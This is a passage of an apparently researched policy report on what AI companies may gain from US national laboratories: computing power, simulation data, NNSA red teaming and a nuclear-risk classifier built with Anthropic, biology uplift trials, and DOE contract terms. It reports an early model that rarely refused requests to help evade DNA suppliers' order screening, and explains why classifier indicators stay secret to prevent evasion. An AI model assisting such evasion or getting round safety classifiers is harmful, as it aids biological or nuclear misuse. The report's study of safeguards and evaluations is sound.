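DOE's newest arrangements could reverse who supplies computing power to whom. In October 2025, DOE announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD that covers Lux and a larger machine called Discovery, due in 2028. According to an official cited by Reuters, DOE would host the computers, the companies would pay for them, and both sides would share the computing power. Gil later described this model to Congress.

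Lux's industrial partners, AMD, Oracle and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, could in principle use their share of the machine to train commercial models. DOE does not appear to have published how large that share is or what the companies may do with it. None of the three is a leading developer of general AI models, but they could rent their share to one if the contract allows.

At the same $3 an hour, which is probably too low for a Rubin chip, Solstice's full capacity would rent for about $2.6 billion a year. A tenth of that capacity would be worth $260 million a year, more than OpenAI's whole pledge. It would still be a modest addition for a company the size of Anthropic, which said in October 2025 that its deal with Google for up to a million AI chips was worth tens of billions of dollars. It would mean far more to a small developer such as Arcee, which trained its Trinity Large model on about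 2,000 Nvidia chips.

Buck described Argonne's machines as a resource "for all of the scientists" and did not mention commercial training. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility says scientists will also be able to train large models through the American Science Cloud, which serves DOE's laboratories and "partner institutions". If those institutions include AI companies, the terms of use will matter more than the machines' size.

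DOE also offers land for private data centres and power plants. In July 2025 it chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It had earlier set a goal of having data centres operating on its land by the end of 2027. Developers would pay for the buildings and probably rent the capacity to AI companies, which could use it for commercial models if the lease allowed.

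A company mainly gains speed from such a site, because electricity and permits can delay a data centre by years. Getting computing power sooner could be valuable, but it would improve a model at everything, including programming and translation, and would not favour weapons-adjacent science. A company that builds a data centre beside a laboratory also gets no automatic right to the laboratory's files. Rivals can build on private land, as xAI did in Memphis.

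| Resource | Who may use it | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Venado | Staff of the three weapons laboratories | National security research |
| DOE's open supercomputers | Outside scientists, including company staff, who apply for time | Usually free for research they publish; companies pay for private work |
| Equinox and Solstice | Scientists; any company share is not public | Science, including training and running AI models |
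| Lux | DOE and its industrial partners | Science for DOE; the companies' permitted uses are not public |
| Data centres on DOE land | Developers and their customers | Commercial work, if the lease allows |
| Pledged credits and tools | Researchers in the Genesis Mission | Their own projects |

The government is also paying for some computing of its own. The Department of War and Livermore are developing the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a computing environment for biological defence. According to Skinner, its budget is to rise from $30 million in fiscal 2026 to $150 million in 2027. It is unclear whether any AI company will be able to use the Forge.

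### Simulation output as training data

A company could also benefit from a government supercomputer by receiving simulation results, even without running its own models there. A simulation code typically divides an object into small cells or individual atoms, applies the laws of physics to each over a tiny time step, and repeats the calculation, often millions of times. Each run links a set of starting conditions to an outcome. An AI model trained on enough of these runs can learn to predict the outcome directly, in seconds instead of days.

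Developers can also turn the simulation runs into problems for a general model and reward the model when its answer matches the simulation. If a company wanted as many problems as FutureHouse used for its chemistry model, and each answer took one hour of simulation on one chip, the whole set would take about ten days on Venado and less than three hours on Colossus.

AI companies therefore have enough computing power to make such data themselves. Their chips are less well suited to the 64-bit arithmetic that many simulations need, but the companies have a lot of chips. The 200,000 older chips in Colossus can each do about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 6.8 exaflops together, while El Capitan has a theoretical peak of about 2.8 exaflops. In practice, a cluster built for AI would probably run these simulations less efficiently, and some newer AI chips are much slower than the older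 ones at 64-bit arithmetic.

Access to the codes varies. Anyone can download LAMMPS, a Sandia program that simulates how atoms move. MCNP, a Los Alamos code that tracks radiation through materials, is widely used in reactor design and medicine, but it requires a licence and is subject to export controls. The codes that simulate nuclear weapons are classified, and so is much of their output.

The laboratories' advantage is that they have checked their codes against experiments for decades. A simulation can be precise and still wrong, and a model trained on its output will learn the same mistakes. A company can compare its results for ordinary molecules, such as those Meta simulated for *Open Molecules 2025*, with published measurements, but there may be few public measurements for a metal under extreme pressure or a fuel in an unusual reactor. In such cases, a rival could run just as many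 simulations but would have less reason to trust them.

Unclassified simulation output of this kind could give a partner company an advantage in science related to weapons, but no large AI company is known to have received it for training a commercial model. The known projects, such as Arcee's Genesis-Science-1, mostly involve open models. Buck said that early work in fusion and molecular dynamics showed how an open model can be adapted to a specific field.

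## What companies learn from weapons and biology experts

Expert judgement may be the hardest asset at a national laboratory for a rival to copy. Few people can tell whether a chatbot has answered a question about nuclear weapons correctly, and the law limits what they may say about it. A company can rent a supercomputer and sometimes simulate data it lacks, but it has no similar substitute for this expertise.

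### Why companies cannot test nuclear knowledge alone

To test a model on a subject, a company needs questions, correct answers and someone who can grade replies that the answer key does not cover. It can buy all of these in most sciences, but not in weapons design, where the correct answers are Restricted Data.

An AI company might also produce secrets by accident when it tests its models. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a precedent. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work, and the Atomic Energy Act made it illegal to distribute. If a model did the same in reply to a tester, the transcript could be Restricted Data under the Act. The tester could not then lawfully email an expert to ask whether the design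 would work. A company that tried hard to provoke such answers would be collecting material it is not allowed to hold.

The leading developers have run into this problem together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, held workshops on nuclear risk in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. According to its *Research Update* (2026), experts warned at the outset that progress would be difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The Forum instead studied whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a civilian plant. Even there, much of the information about threats and weak points is sensitive or classified, and without it a company struggles to design a realistic test or decide which results should worry it. Money and talent probably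 can't replace cleared experts, since these six companies have plenty of both and still ran into this problem.

Companies can do much more by themselves in biology. Anthropic reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that models were approaching, and sometimes exceeding, expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but it has published nothing as specific about nuclear weapons.

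NNSA could in principle test any developer's models, so a company would gain a lead only if the agency tested its models earlier or told it more. Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, told Axios in November 2024 that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". The month before, President Biden had called on DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

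### How NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier

NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment and could compare its answers with what they knew from classified work, which Anthropic's own testers could not do.

Next, according to Anthropic, NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that could be shared with Anthropic's team, and it controlled what knowledge passed from the secure environment to the company. An indicator can identify a worrying line of questioning without revealing the correct answer.

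Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier. It works much like a spam filter, labelling conversations as they happen.

Because NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on invented conversations. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate others, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put their number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the labels its experts expected. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

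Anthropic probably learned more from these rounds than from the list alone. When an expert says a prompt is harmless, the company learns a little more about where the boundary lies. The mosaic effect applies to corrections too, so NNSA had reason to limit how many it gave and how finely they distinguished between cases.

### Test results and false alarms

In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged no harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios pointed out that it labeled the remaining 5.2% of concerning prompts as benign.

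These figures also show what kind of test it was. All the errors were missed prompts, so the share of concerning prompts in the test, *h*, must satisfy:

*h* × 5.2% = 3.8%, so *h* ≈ 73%

If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones. Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would have a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09).

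Real traffic is very different, because almost nobody who asks about nuclear physics is building a bomb. Suppose Claude has a million conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are concerning. At the tested detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of those. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

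Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on some real conversations. News from the Middle East had led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which the company calls hierarchical summarisation, reviews several flagged conversations together. With that extra context, it correctly identified these as harmless.

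The classifier also caught some deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair but small blind test, and the company gave no error rates for real users. The synthetic test could not show how the classifier would handle an approach that NNSA had not thought of, because both the classifier and the test prompts were based on NNSA's indicators and examples. Anthropic would need further advice to keep up with new models and tactics, but the joint work ended during the government's exclusion of the company in 2026.

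### What other developers received

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for any developer that wanted to build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". A rival could copy the method from a blog post, but it would still need NNSA to provide the indicators and check the results.

Anthropic also said it was making "these resources" available to other leading AI companies, without specifying whether they included the indicators or the classifier, neither of which is public. There is a good reason to keep the list of indicators secret, even though it is not a weapons design, because publishing it would help people evade the classifier. The findings from the year of red teaming have also stayed private, although Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

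The Frontier Model Forum has released little on AI and nuclear security. On its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, it promises shared threat models, evaluations and safeguards, but says it will publish material only after experts have reviewed it for hazards. The workshops produced a public paper, *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025). In its January 2026 update, the Forum mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard and listed shared tests that need no classified information as possible future work, so the industry apparently still lacked a common nuclear test five months after Anthropic's announcement.

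Members of the Frontier Model Forum may have received more in private. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page describes exchanges about model weaknesses, threats, and dangerous capabilities, including nuclear ones. Google or OpenAI could have obtained useful details this way. Axios did not name xAI among the members.

### Khlaaf's objection

Some experts doubt that the classifier protects anyone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, criticised the project in Gault's (2025) WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan*. According to the AI Now Institute, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it can't reveal them and the classifier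 is moot.

The Phillips case counts against this argument. Phillips had no access to secrets either, yet he combined public facts into a design that the government thought it had to classify. A model has been trained on far more physics than an undergraduate has read, and it might combine facts in the same way. Anthropic says it is pursuing the project because models are becoming more capable, so a safeguard with little to catch in 2025 could have more later.

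Khlaaf's point is stronger against the early red teaming. NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from early 2024. If it gave no dangerous answers, that might only mean it had learned too little physics, and the same questions might not reveal the dangers of a better model. Only the findings, which are secret, would show whether this happened.

Drawing on its workshops, the Forum suggested that it may make more sense to strengthen security at nuclear sites than to concentrate on what AI models can do, because a would-be bomb maker's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material. That reasoning applies best to terrorists. A government that already has a reactor or an enrichment plant may be short of knowledge instead. Axios described the classifier as a way to spot a spy probing for weapons secrets.

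If Khlaaf is right, the project also gave Anthropic little advantage over its rivals. If a filter guards only common knowledge, a competitor could build it from textbooks and newspaper articles, without a year of help from NNSA.

### The Los Alamos biology study

OpenAI's work with Los Alamos dealt with practical laboratory skill. A novice may read perfect instructions and still ruin the experiment, so written tests can overstate the danger from a chatbot. "Uplift" is how much better people do with AI than without it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), the team had already found that GPT-4 gave mild uplift on written tasks related to biological threats, and now wanted to measure uplift in hands-on lab work.

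OpenAI originally planned to test both experts and novices, who would show their equipment to GPT-4o through a camera and talk to it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller study, in which ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of this kind of laboratory work typed their questions to o1. In early trials with voice and video, volunteers had found the system distracting and mostly relied on text. The model also repeatedly told them to press a red button that their machines did not have.

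The task was to get harmless bacteria to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, by inserting a gene for it. This took about three days. The researchers randomly assigned five people to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet without AI. Anyone who failed could try once more.

| Result | Internet only (5 people) | o1 and internet (5 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
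| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Analysis confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

The AI group did better on every line, but the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence that o1 helped. Seven of the ten people finished, four of them in the AI group. If o1 had made no difference, randomly dividing the ten people into two groups of five would have put at least four of the seven finishers in the AI group half the time (in 126 of 252 possible divisions). Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it lacked the statistical power to show an effect. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate of both groups.

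Los Alamos National Laboratory's July 2025 summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, stated more confidently that the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' skills.

The laboratory paid for the study from its own research budget, and OpenAI provided access to the models and technical help from two employees. OpenAI therefore had its product tested at a supervised bench, with qualified observers, largely at public expense. But the laboratory published the results and its advice on designing such studies, so OpenAI's competitors can learn from them too. OpenAI's private benefit would be whatever else its staff gathered during the study, such as transcripts showing where the model confused people.

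No larger follow-up with Los Alamos appears to have come out. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) referred to the evaluations in the past tense. It also promised some trusted laboratory leaders early access to new models so that they could prepare evaluations and other work. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* named Los Alamos among the outside organisations the company had worked with on biosecurity. Lawrence Livermore is using GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, to look for medical countermeasures to biological threats. OpenAI said it would use what it learned from such early deployments to refine safeguards and access, but did not mention improving the model's abilities in biology.

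### Biology experts outside the national laboratories

Neither Google nor xAI appears to have published a comparable bench study with a national laboratory, but a private group tested Google's models in a much larger trial.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 novices for eight weeks at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the others had the internet without AI. Participants worked on safe tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial found no significant benefit from AI, with 5.2% of the AI group completing the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4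 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Active Site, a small research organisation, ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund it. The trial had 15 times as many participants as the Los Alamos study, which came out two months earlier. The companies could all read the results at the same time.

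A later reanalysis shows how much outside experts can find in such a trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND, a think tank. They looked at a task that began with choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer. The original study had counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, often because the AI had given them bad advice. Twelve of those 29 succeeded:

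12 / 29 ≈ 41%

Poor manual skill was therefore a smaller part of the problem than the trial had suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on written tests as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

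OpenAI also gets much of its biology expertise from other companies and academics. It worked with a start-up, Red Queen Bio, on bench experiments in which, according to OpenAI, GPT-5 made a routine cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. With Ginkgo Bioworks, it connected the model to an automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, 2026). It also built a test from 21 unpublished experimental results that it collected from seven academics (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). The model has to predict which hypotheses the experiments supported. Any developer with a budget and some contacts could build a similar test.

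### Making a model safer or more capable

Experts can give a company safety knowledge, which helps it recognise dangerous requests and stop its model from fulfilling them. They can also give it capability knowledge, which helps the model reach correct answers. A partner company needs capability knowledge to get ahead in weapons-adjacent science.

NNSA gave Anthropic mostly safety knowledge. Labeling 300 prompts as concerning or harmless conveys at most 300 bits of information, about as much as 38 letters of text. The indicators and example prompts contain more, but they are meant to describe what a worrying question looks like, and a model could learn all of them without getting better at physics.

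Safety knowledge can still improve the product without adding to the underlying model's knowledge. A company that cannot tell a reactor engineer from a bomb maker may refuse both. With a precise classifier, Claude can answer more of the engineer's questions, which may lead nuclear engineers to prefer it.

Graded answers are different because a company can use them in either direction. Suppose an expert gives an answer *a* to a question *q* a grade *g*(*q*, *a*) for accuracy. The company can base the reward, *r*, in reinforcement learning on that grade. If it sets

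*r* = *g*(*q*, *a*)

accurate answers become more likely. If it sets *r* = −*g*(*q*, *a*) for dangerous questions, they become less likely. In practice, developers usually train a model to refuse such questions instead of answering them badly, but they can use the same grades to find out which ones it answers dangerously well.

Experts' grades of a model's answers can serve both safety and model improvement only if they measure accuracy or usefulness, reach the company lawfully, and come with permission to train on them. Grades of nuclear weapons design answers can't lawfully reach an uncleared developer, because an expert who confirms that an answer is correct reveals Restricted Data. NNSA can tell the developer that a question is worrying, but not whether the model answered it correctly. The developer therefore learns some of what it needs for safety, but not what would make the model better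 at designing weapons.

Most of biology has no such barrier. The imaginary red button at Los Alamos is a small example. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested that developers might reduce the risk by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. A product team could instead use the same observation to improve the model's instructions. OpenAI has not said whether it did either.

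OpenAI's own tests are relevant to both scientific benefits and misuse. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers beneficial capabilities, such as medicinal chemistry, alongside risks, such as knowledge of virology. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks meant to help scientists, but a model that reads experimental results more reliably would also be more useful to someone with bad intentions.

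Some feedback from experts is purely about safety. SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided a new version that refused every such request. SecureBio produced its preliminary findings in four days and received updated versions a week later, whereas NNSA and Anthropic spent a year testing before they began to build safeguards. A private group can evidently do this work in biology, and do it faster.

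Once a company trains a model on a small set of expert questions, it also can't use them to test what the model can do with unfamiliar problems. If OpenAI trained on the 21 unpublished results, it would lose its test and gain very little training data. With thousands of graded answers, it could train on some and keep the rest for testing.

A partner company could most plausibly collect large numbers of expert judgements in unclassified fields where the national laboratories employ a large share of the experts, such as reactor physics and the behaviour of metals under pressure. Laboratory scientists in these fields are allowed to discuss whether an answer is right, and a rival would have trouble finding enough equally qualified people elsewhere. OpenAI's Jam Session is the only publicly known case of a partner company gathering laboratory scientists' judgements on that scale.

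## Who may join, on what terms, and who owns the results

OpenAI's Jam Session gave it a lead only if other developers could not arrange a similar session. Data and computing time also give a company a lead only if its competitors cannot get them. What a partner company gains depends on who else DOE admits and what each contract allows the company to keep.

### The partner lists

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memoranda with 24 organisations. By June 2026 its partner page listed 66. Every December signatory except Anthropic was still there, so 43 were new.

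Few of the newcomers compete with OpenAI. MP Materials mines rare earths, ISO New England runs a power grid, GE Aerospace builds jet engines, and many others supply chips, software or laboratory equipment. The closest to model development are Hugging Face, whose website hosts open models for anyone to download, and research groups such as FutureHouse and Lila Sciences. The list had nearly tripled since December, but the number of big developers of general models, the companies that might race each other for a lead, had fallen from five to four. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI remained.

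Meta, Reflection AI, Arcee and Together AI, a cloud company that specialises in open models, were all missing from the June list, as was every university. Their absence is poor evidence that they lacked access. Together AI (2026) had announced in April that it was joining the Mission. By May, Reflection had agreed to supply models to all 17 laboratories, although it had not yet released a frontier model. Axios reported that Reflection would also use DOE's computing power across Genesis projects, which may only mean running its models there for scientists. Meta and Arcee announced their roles after June. Arcee, a small developer, has the best-documented route to unreleased laboratory material despite its absence from the list.

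Several of the 66, including Nokia and Siemens, are European. The list included no foreign developer of leading general models, such as France's Mistral.

By August the Department of Energy's page no longer had the list of partners, and no newer complete list appears to be public. Outsiders can count the partners from DOE's later announcements but can't easily check who they are.

### What a listing confers

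Each partner named in December signed a memorandum of understanding with DOE, but their existing ties to the department differed. Amazon Web Services was already building AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. Radical AI had no active project with DOE. Its chief executive, Joseph Krause, said the company "went back and forth" with the department to fit the memorandum to its speciality, automated laboratories. The text may therefore differ from one partner to another.

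Joining the consortium is a separate step. Scale AI, which prepares training data for other developers, signed an MOU and joined the consortium later, FedScoop reported. In July the Department of Energy counted 41 members from outside its laboratories and sites, so at least 25 of the 66 listed partners had not joined. Members can attend workshops and showcases, and they sit on working groups that, according to FedScoop, deal with data governance and "federated data sharing", among other things. A company in those groups could hear early which data the laboratories are preparing, and might influence the format. The benefit is modest, and membership does not by itself give anyone a dataset.

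When Anthropic announced its partnership, it described something closer to data access, saying Claude could "access fifty years of DOE research" and use it as context to suggest ideas or find patterns in old data. This is inference, like Terrier at Los Alamos, so it does not train Claude.

Universities mostly enter by winning grants. Irving (2026), in *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding*, reported awards to five teams at the University of Texas at Austin, and UW–Madison News' *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (2026) reported five more at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. DOE began bringing academic institutions into the consortium only in July, five months after it launched. A university team with an award may well work more closely with laboratory data than a company that has only an MOU.

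### Section 5(c) of the executive order

Section 5(c) calls for standard rules instead of case-by-case bargaining. The Federal Register text requires the Secretary of Energy to establish standard agreements and vetting procedures, and to set clear policies on trade secrets and on who may own, license and sell what the Mission produces, including discoveries from experiments that an AI system directs. The Secretary must also hold outsiders to uniform, strict rules on data access and cybersecurity.

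Unlike many of the order's other tasks, these have no deadline. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that DOE turned away could not sue based on section 5(c) alone.

The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients early on, in *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, that forthcoming guidance would determine who could collaborate and who could get data and computing power. Some of that guidance was still unfinished in March 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) said in a presentation that an expert group was "devising" the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. No finished version appears to be public.

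On 2 July 2026 the Department of Energy posted *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of templates for teams that win money in its $293 million funding round. An "other transaction" is a flexible federal contract that is neither a grant nor an ordinary purchase. The set includes a data use agreement and a "bridge agreement" between a laboratory and an outside participant. These templates are the closest thing to published rules on who owns a model trained on federal data.

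### Who would own a model trained on laboratory data

For a model that a team fine-tunes during a project, the data use agreement has three options:

- The party that develops the fine-tuned model owns the new weights, subject to the licence of the model underneath.
- The laboratory and the participant own the new weights jointly.
- The laboratory owns the architecture and the training code, and the participant owns the weights for the particular task.

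Under the first and third options, a company could be the sole owner of weights it fine-tuned on a laboratory's unclassified data. This is probably the strongest documentary evidence that access could build a lead. The first option also gives companies with closed models a reason to do the training themselves. OpenAI would be reluctant to give a laboratory its weights for an unclassified project, so it would probably run the fine-tuning and own the result. With an open model, the laboratory can do the fine-tuning and keep the weights, which is another reason for Gil to prefer open models.

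Owning the fine-tuned model does not give the company unrestricted use of the laboratory's data. The template treats whatever a party owned before the project as "background" material. The other party may use it only for the project and must stop afterwards unless it gets a separate licence. Without one, a company that signed these terms could not lawfully put a laboratory's archive into the pretraining data for its next general model.

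The rights to new data and models from the project are wider. Everyone on the team may use them for the project and for internal, non-commercial research, but the parties must coordinate to sell them or distribute them externally. The agreement offers two ways to deploy the finished model. In one, the company may distribute the model and related data as needed to deploy it in the United States, and DOE agrees not to share unpublished material with outsiders for two years after the project. In the other, DOE and the laboratory's contractor deploy the model, and the company may keep using and modifying the unpublished material but may not distribute it.

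The second arrangement is open to dispute. If the company trains its general chatbot on a new dataset from the project and sells access to the chatbot, it has plainly made commercial use of the dataset without giving it to anyone. A careful laboratory would settle in the contract, before work began, whether this is allowed.

A separate clause limits AI companies that are only suppliers. Teams may use only cloud and other outside services that both sides have approved, and the provider must be unable to keep the data or train on them. If a university team pastes protected measurements into ChatGPT, OpenAI gets no right to train on them. To get that right, OpenAI would have to sign the project agreement as a participant. DOE's counts do not show how many AI developers have done so.

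The Department of Energy (DOE) also included some safeguards for research that could aid weapons development. Before releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen or a chemical weapon, a team must red-team the model and assess its safety, and the team may restrict access to the model or withhold it. The funding agreement covers only unclassified research and gives the winner no access to secrets. If the work produces information about making or using plutonium or enriched uranium, the winner must submit it to DOE for classification review and restrict access in the meantime.

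All of this describes a template, and teams negotiate the final terms. They may black out business-sensitive passages in the copy they send to DOE. OpenAI, Google and the other large developers may have separate agreements with quite different terms, but they have not published any.

### How a CRADA divides the results

The bridge agreement cites the same law as a CRADA and works in much the same way. Under a typical CRADA, the company owns what its employees invent, the laboratory's contractor can own what the laboratory's employees invent, and they share joint inventions. The company also gets an option on an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions, at a reasonable price and within a field the two sides agree in advance. For example, a company might get exclusive use of a new sensor in power stations, while the laboratory could still license it to hospitals. The government keeps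 a free licence to use the inventions itself.

Data matter more to an AI developer than patents do. A patent has to describe the invention publicly, so a rival barred from making or selling the invention can still train a model on the description. A dataset is valuable for training mainly while competitors cannot see it. CRADA law allows the parties to withhold results for up to five years if a company would have treated the same information as a trade secret. The templates for Genesis projects also use a five-year period. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to o3 in just over two years, so five years of exclusive data could cover several generations of models.

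The five years apply only to results of the joint work, so a CRADA cannot make a laboratory's 40-year-old test reports one company's secret. It could give a company a temporary monopoly on new measurements, which DOE hopes the Mission will produce in large quantities.

### One dataset by three routes

Suppose scientists at a national laboratory measure how 5,000 samples of a new reactor alloy weaken under heat and radiation. Nobody else has this data, and a model trained on it might give better advice on reactor materials.

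If the laboratory publishes the measurements, anyone can train on them the same day, including OpenAI and developers in China. This can happen under one version of the bridge agreement, in which the partners claim copyright in the cleaned data and the model's weights, then release both under an open-source licence. The rules against sharing with foreign companies do not apply to public releases. The only advantage for a company that had helped with the project would be having seen the data some months early.

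Now suppose the laboratory makes the measurements with an AI company under a CRADA in January 2027, and the partners mark the data as protected. Rivals might have to wait until January 2032. Under the arrangement in which the company deploys the model, DOE could apparently start sharing the data sooner, at the end of 2030 if the project finished at the end of 2028. In the meantime, the company could train the project's own model on the data, but it would need clear permission to use them in a general commercial model. A rival could try to sign a CRADA with another laboratory and measure the same alloy, if a suitable reactor had time available.

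In the third case, the alloy is for a weapon and the measurements are classified. Cleared staff can train a model on them, but only on an approved system. The company's cleared engineers might help, but they could not take the data or the weights with them. The data does not automatically become public after five years, because Restricted Data stays secret until officials declassify it.

| Route | Who can train on the data at first | When a rival could |
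| --- | --- | --- |
| Open release | Anyone | The same day |
| CRADA | The laboratory and the partner company, as their contract allows | After up to five years, if someone then publishes the data |
| Classified project | Cleared staff on approved systems | Only after declassification, if ever |

Only a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) could give one company's commercial model a lasting lead, and only if the contract let the company use the data beyond the project. No such contract with a large AI developer is public. The best-known project using laboratory data, Arcee's Genesis-Science-1, will produce an open model.

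### Barriers to entry

A company can ask to join by emailing the Department of Energy, but the department promises to open only "parts" of the Platform, and only to "qualified" researchers and companies. Several requirements limit who can join.

Security clearances are the hardest to get. A company needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it, which usually means it already has classified work to do. Its employees generally have to be US citizens, and it must have an approved place to keep secret material. OpenAI and Anthropic had cleared staff or a secure testing arrangement before the Genesis Mission began, so they have a head start on any developer that applies now.

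Unclassified projects have lighter rules, but the Department of Energy (DOE) still reviews each participant for foreign influence, and nobody can appeal its decision. DOE's templates exclude any company controlled by China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus. A company based elsewhere may take part if it is organised to do business in the United States and has premises there, which may explain how Nokia and Siemens could qualify. But for two years after a project, a team needs DOE's written approval to share unpublished results with a foreign-owned company. The templates also count anyone who is not a US citizen, including permanent residents, as a foreign national. This is awkward for AI companies because many of their researchers come from abroad.

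The demands for money and staff are hardest on small developers. Under one form of the funding agreement, the Department of Energy (DOE) pays only after it has accepted a finished stage of the work, so the company has to cover its costs until then. DOE also decides after six months whether the project should continue. The company needs lawyers to negotiate the project agreement, which the team is supposed to sign within 30 days, and engineers to meet federal security standards. In the first round of the open-models programme, DOE gave applicants only a week to offer pretraining data, although it expects a new deadline every three months.

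DOE required large teams in the $293 million round to include a private partner but only encouraged small teams to find one, according to Wilkinson. The requirement works in companies' favour. It does not specify which company, so in principle a start-up can fill the place as well as Google can. But a university that needs a partner will probably look for one with free computing credits and staff who know how to work with a laboratory, and large companies can offer both. The partner also need not be an AI developer, and could be a magnet maker or a power company.

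These barriers favor large American companies over small and foreign ones more than they favor one large company over another. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI can all pay for lawyers, security and staff, and all have some role in the Mission. Small American developers can join too, as Arcee and Reflection have, at least when they offer open models that the laboratories want. Chinese developers are the most clearly excluded, but they can still use whatever DOE releases to everyone.

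### DOE's assurances

The Department of Energy has given two general assurances that the Mission will not favour particular companies. In one, made when it announced the first 24 partners, it said that any products of the Mission would be "architecture-agnostic". It did not define the term, which in computing usually means that software does not depend on one kind of chip or system. This kind of independence would protect AMD from a Platform that ran only on Nvidia's chips, and it might let scientists replace one company's model with another's. It would not give rivals the data a partner had used under a CRADA.

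The other assurance is in section 5(c), which requires the Secretary to structure partnerships to "maximize public benefit". The section gives no test for public benefit, and the phrase can support opposite choices. Open release benefits the public because everyone can use the results. But Congress also meant to benefit the public when it put exclusive licences and five years of confidentiality into CRADA law, on the theory that a company will not pay to develop something its competitors can copy at once. DOE has to choose between these approaches for each project, in contracts it mostly does not publish.

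## How companies without access have performed

If access to the national laboratories gives a company's models a lead, a company that loses access should start to fall behind. Anthropic came close to such a loss in 2026, when the government excluded it from federal work for part of the year while OpenAI, Google and xAI kept their agreements. Chinese developers, which have never had access, offer another comparison.

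### The dispute with the Pentagon

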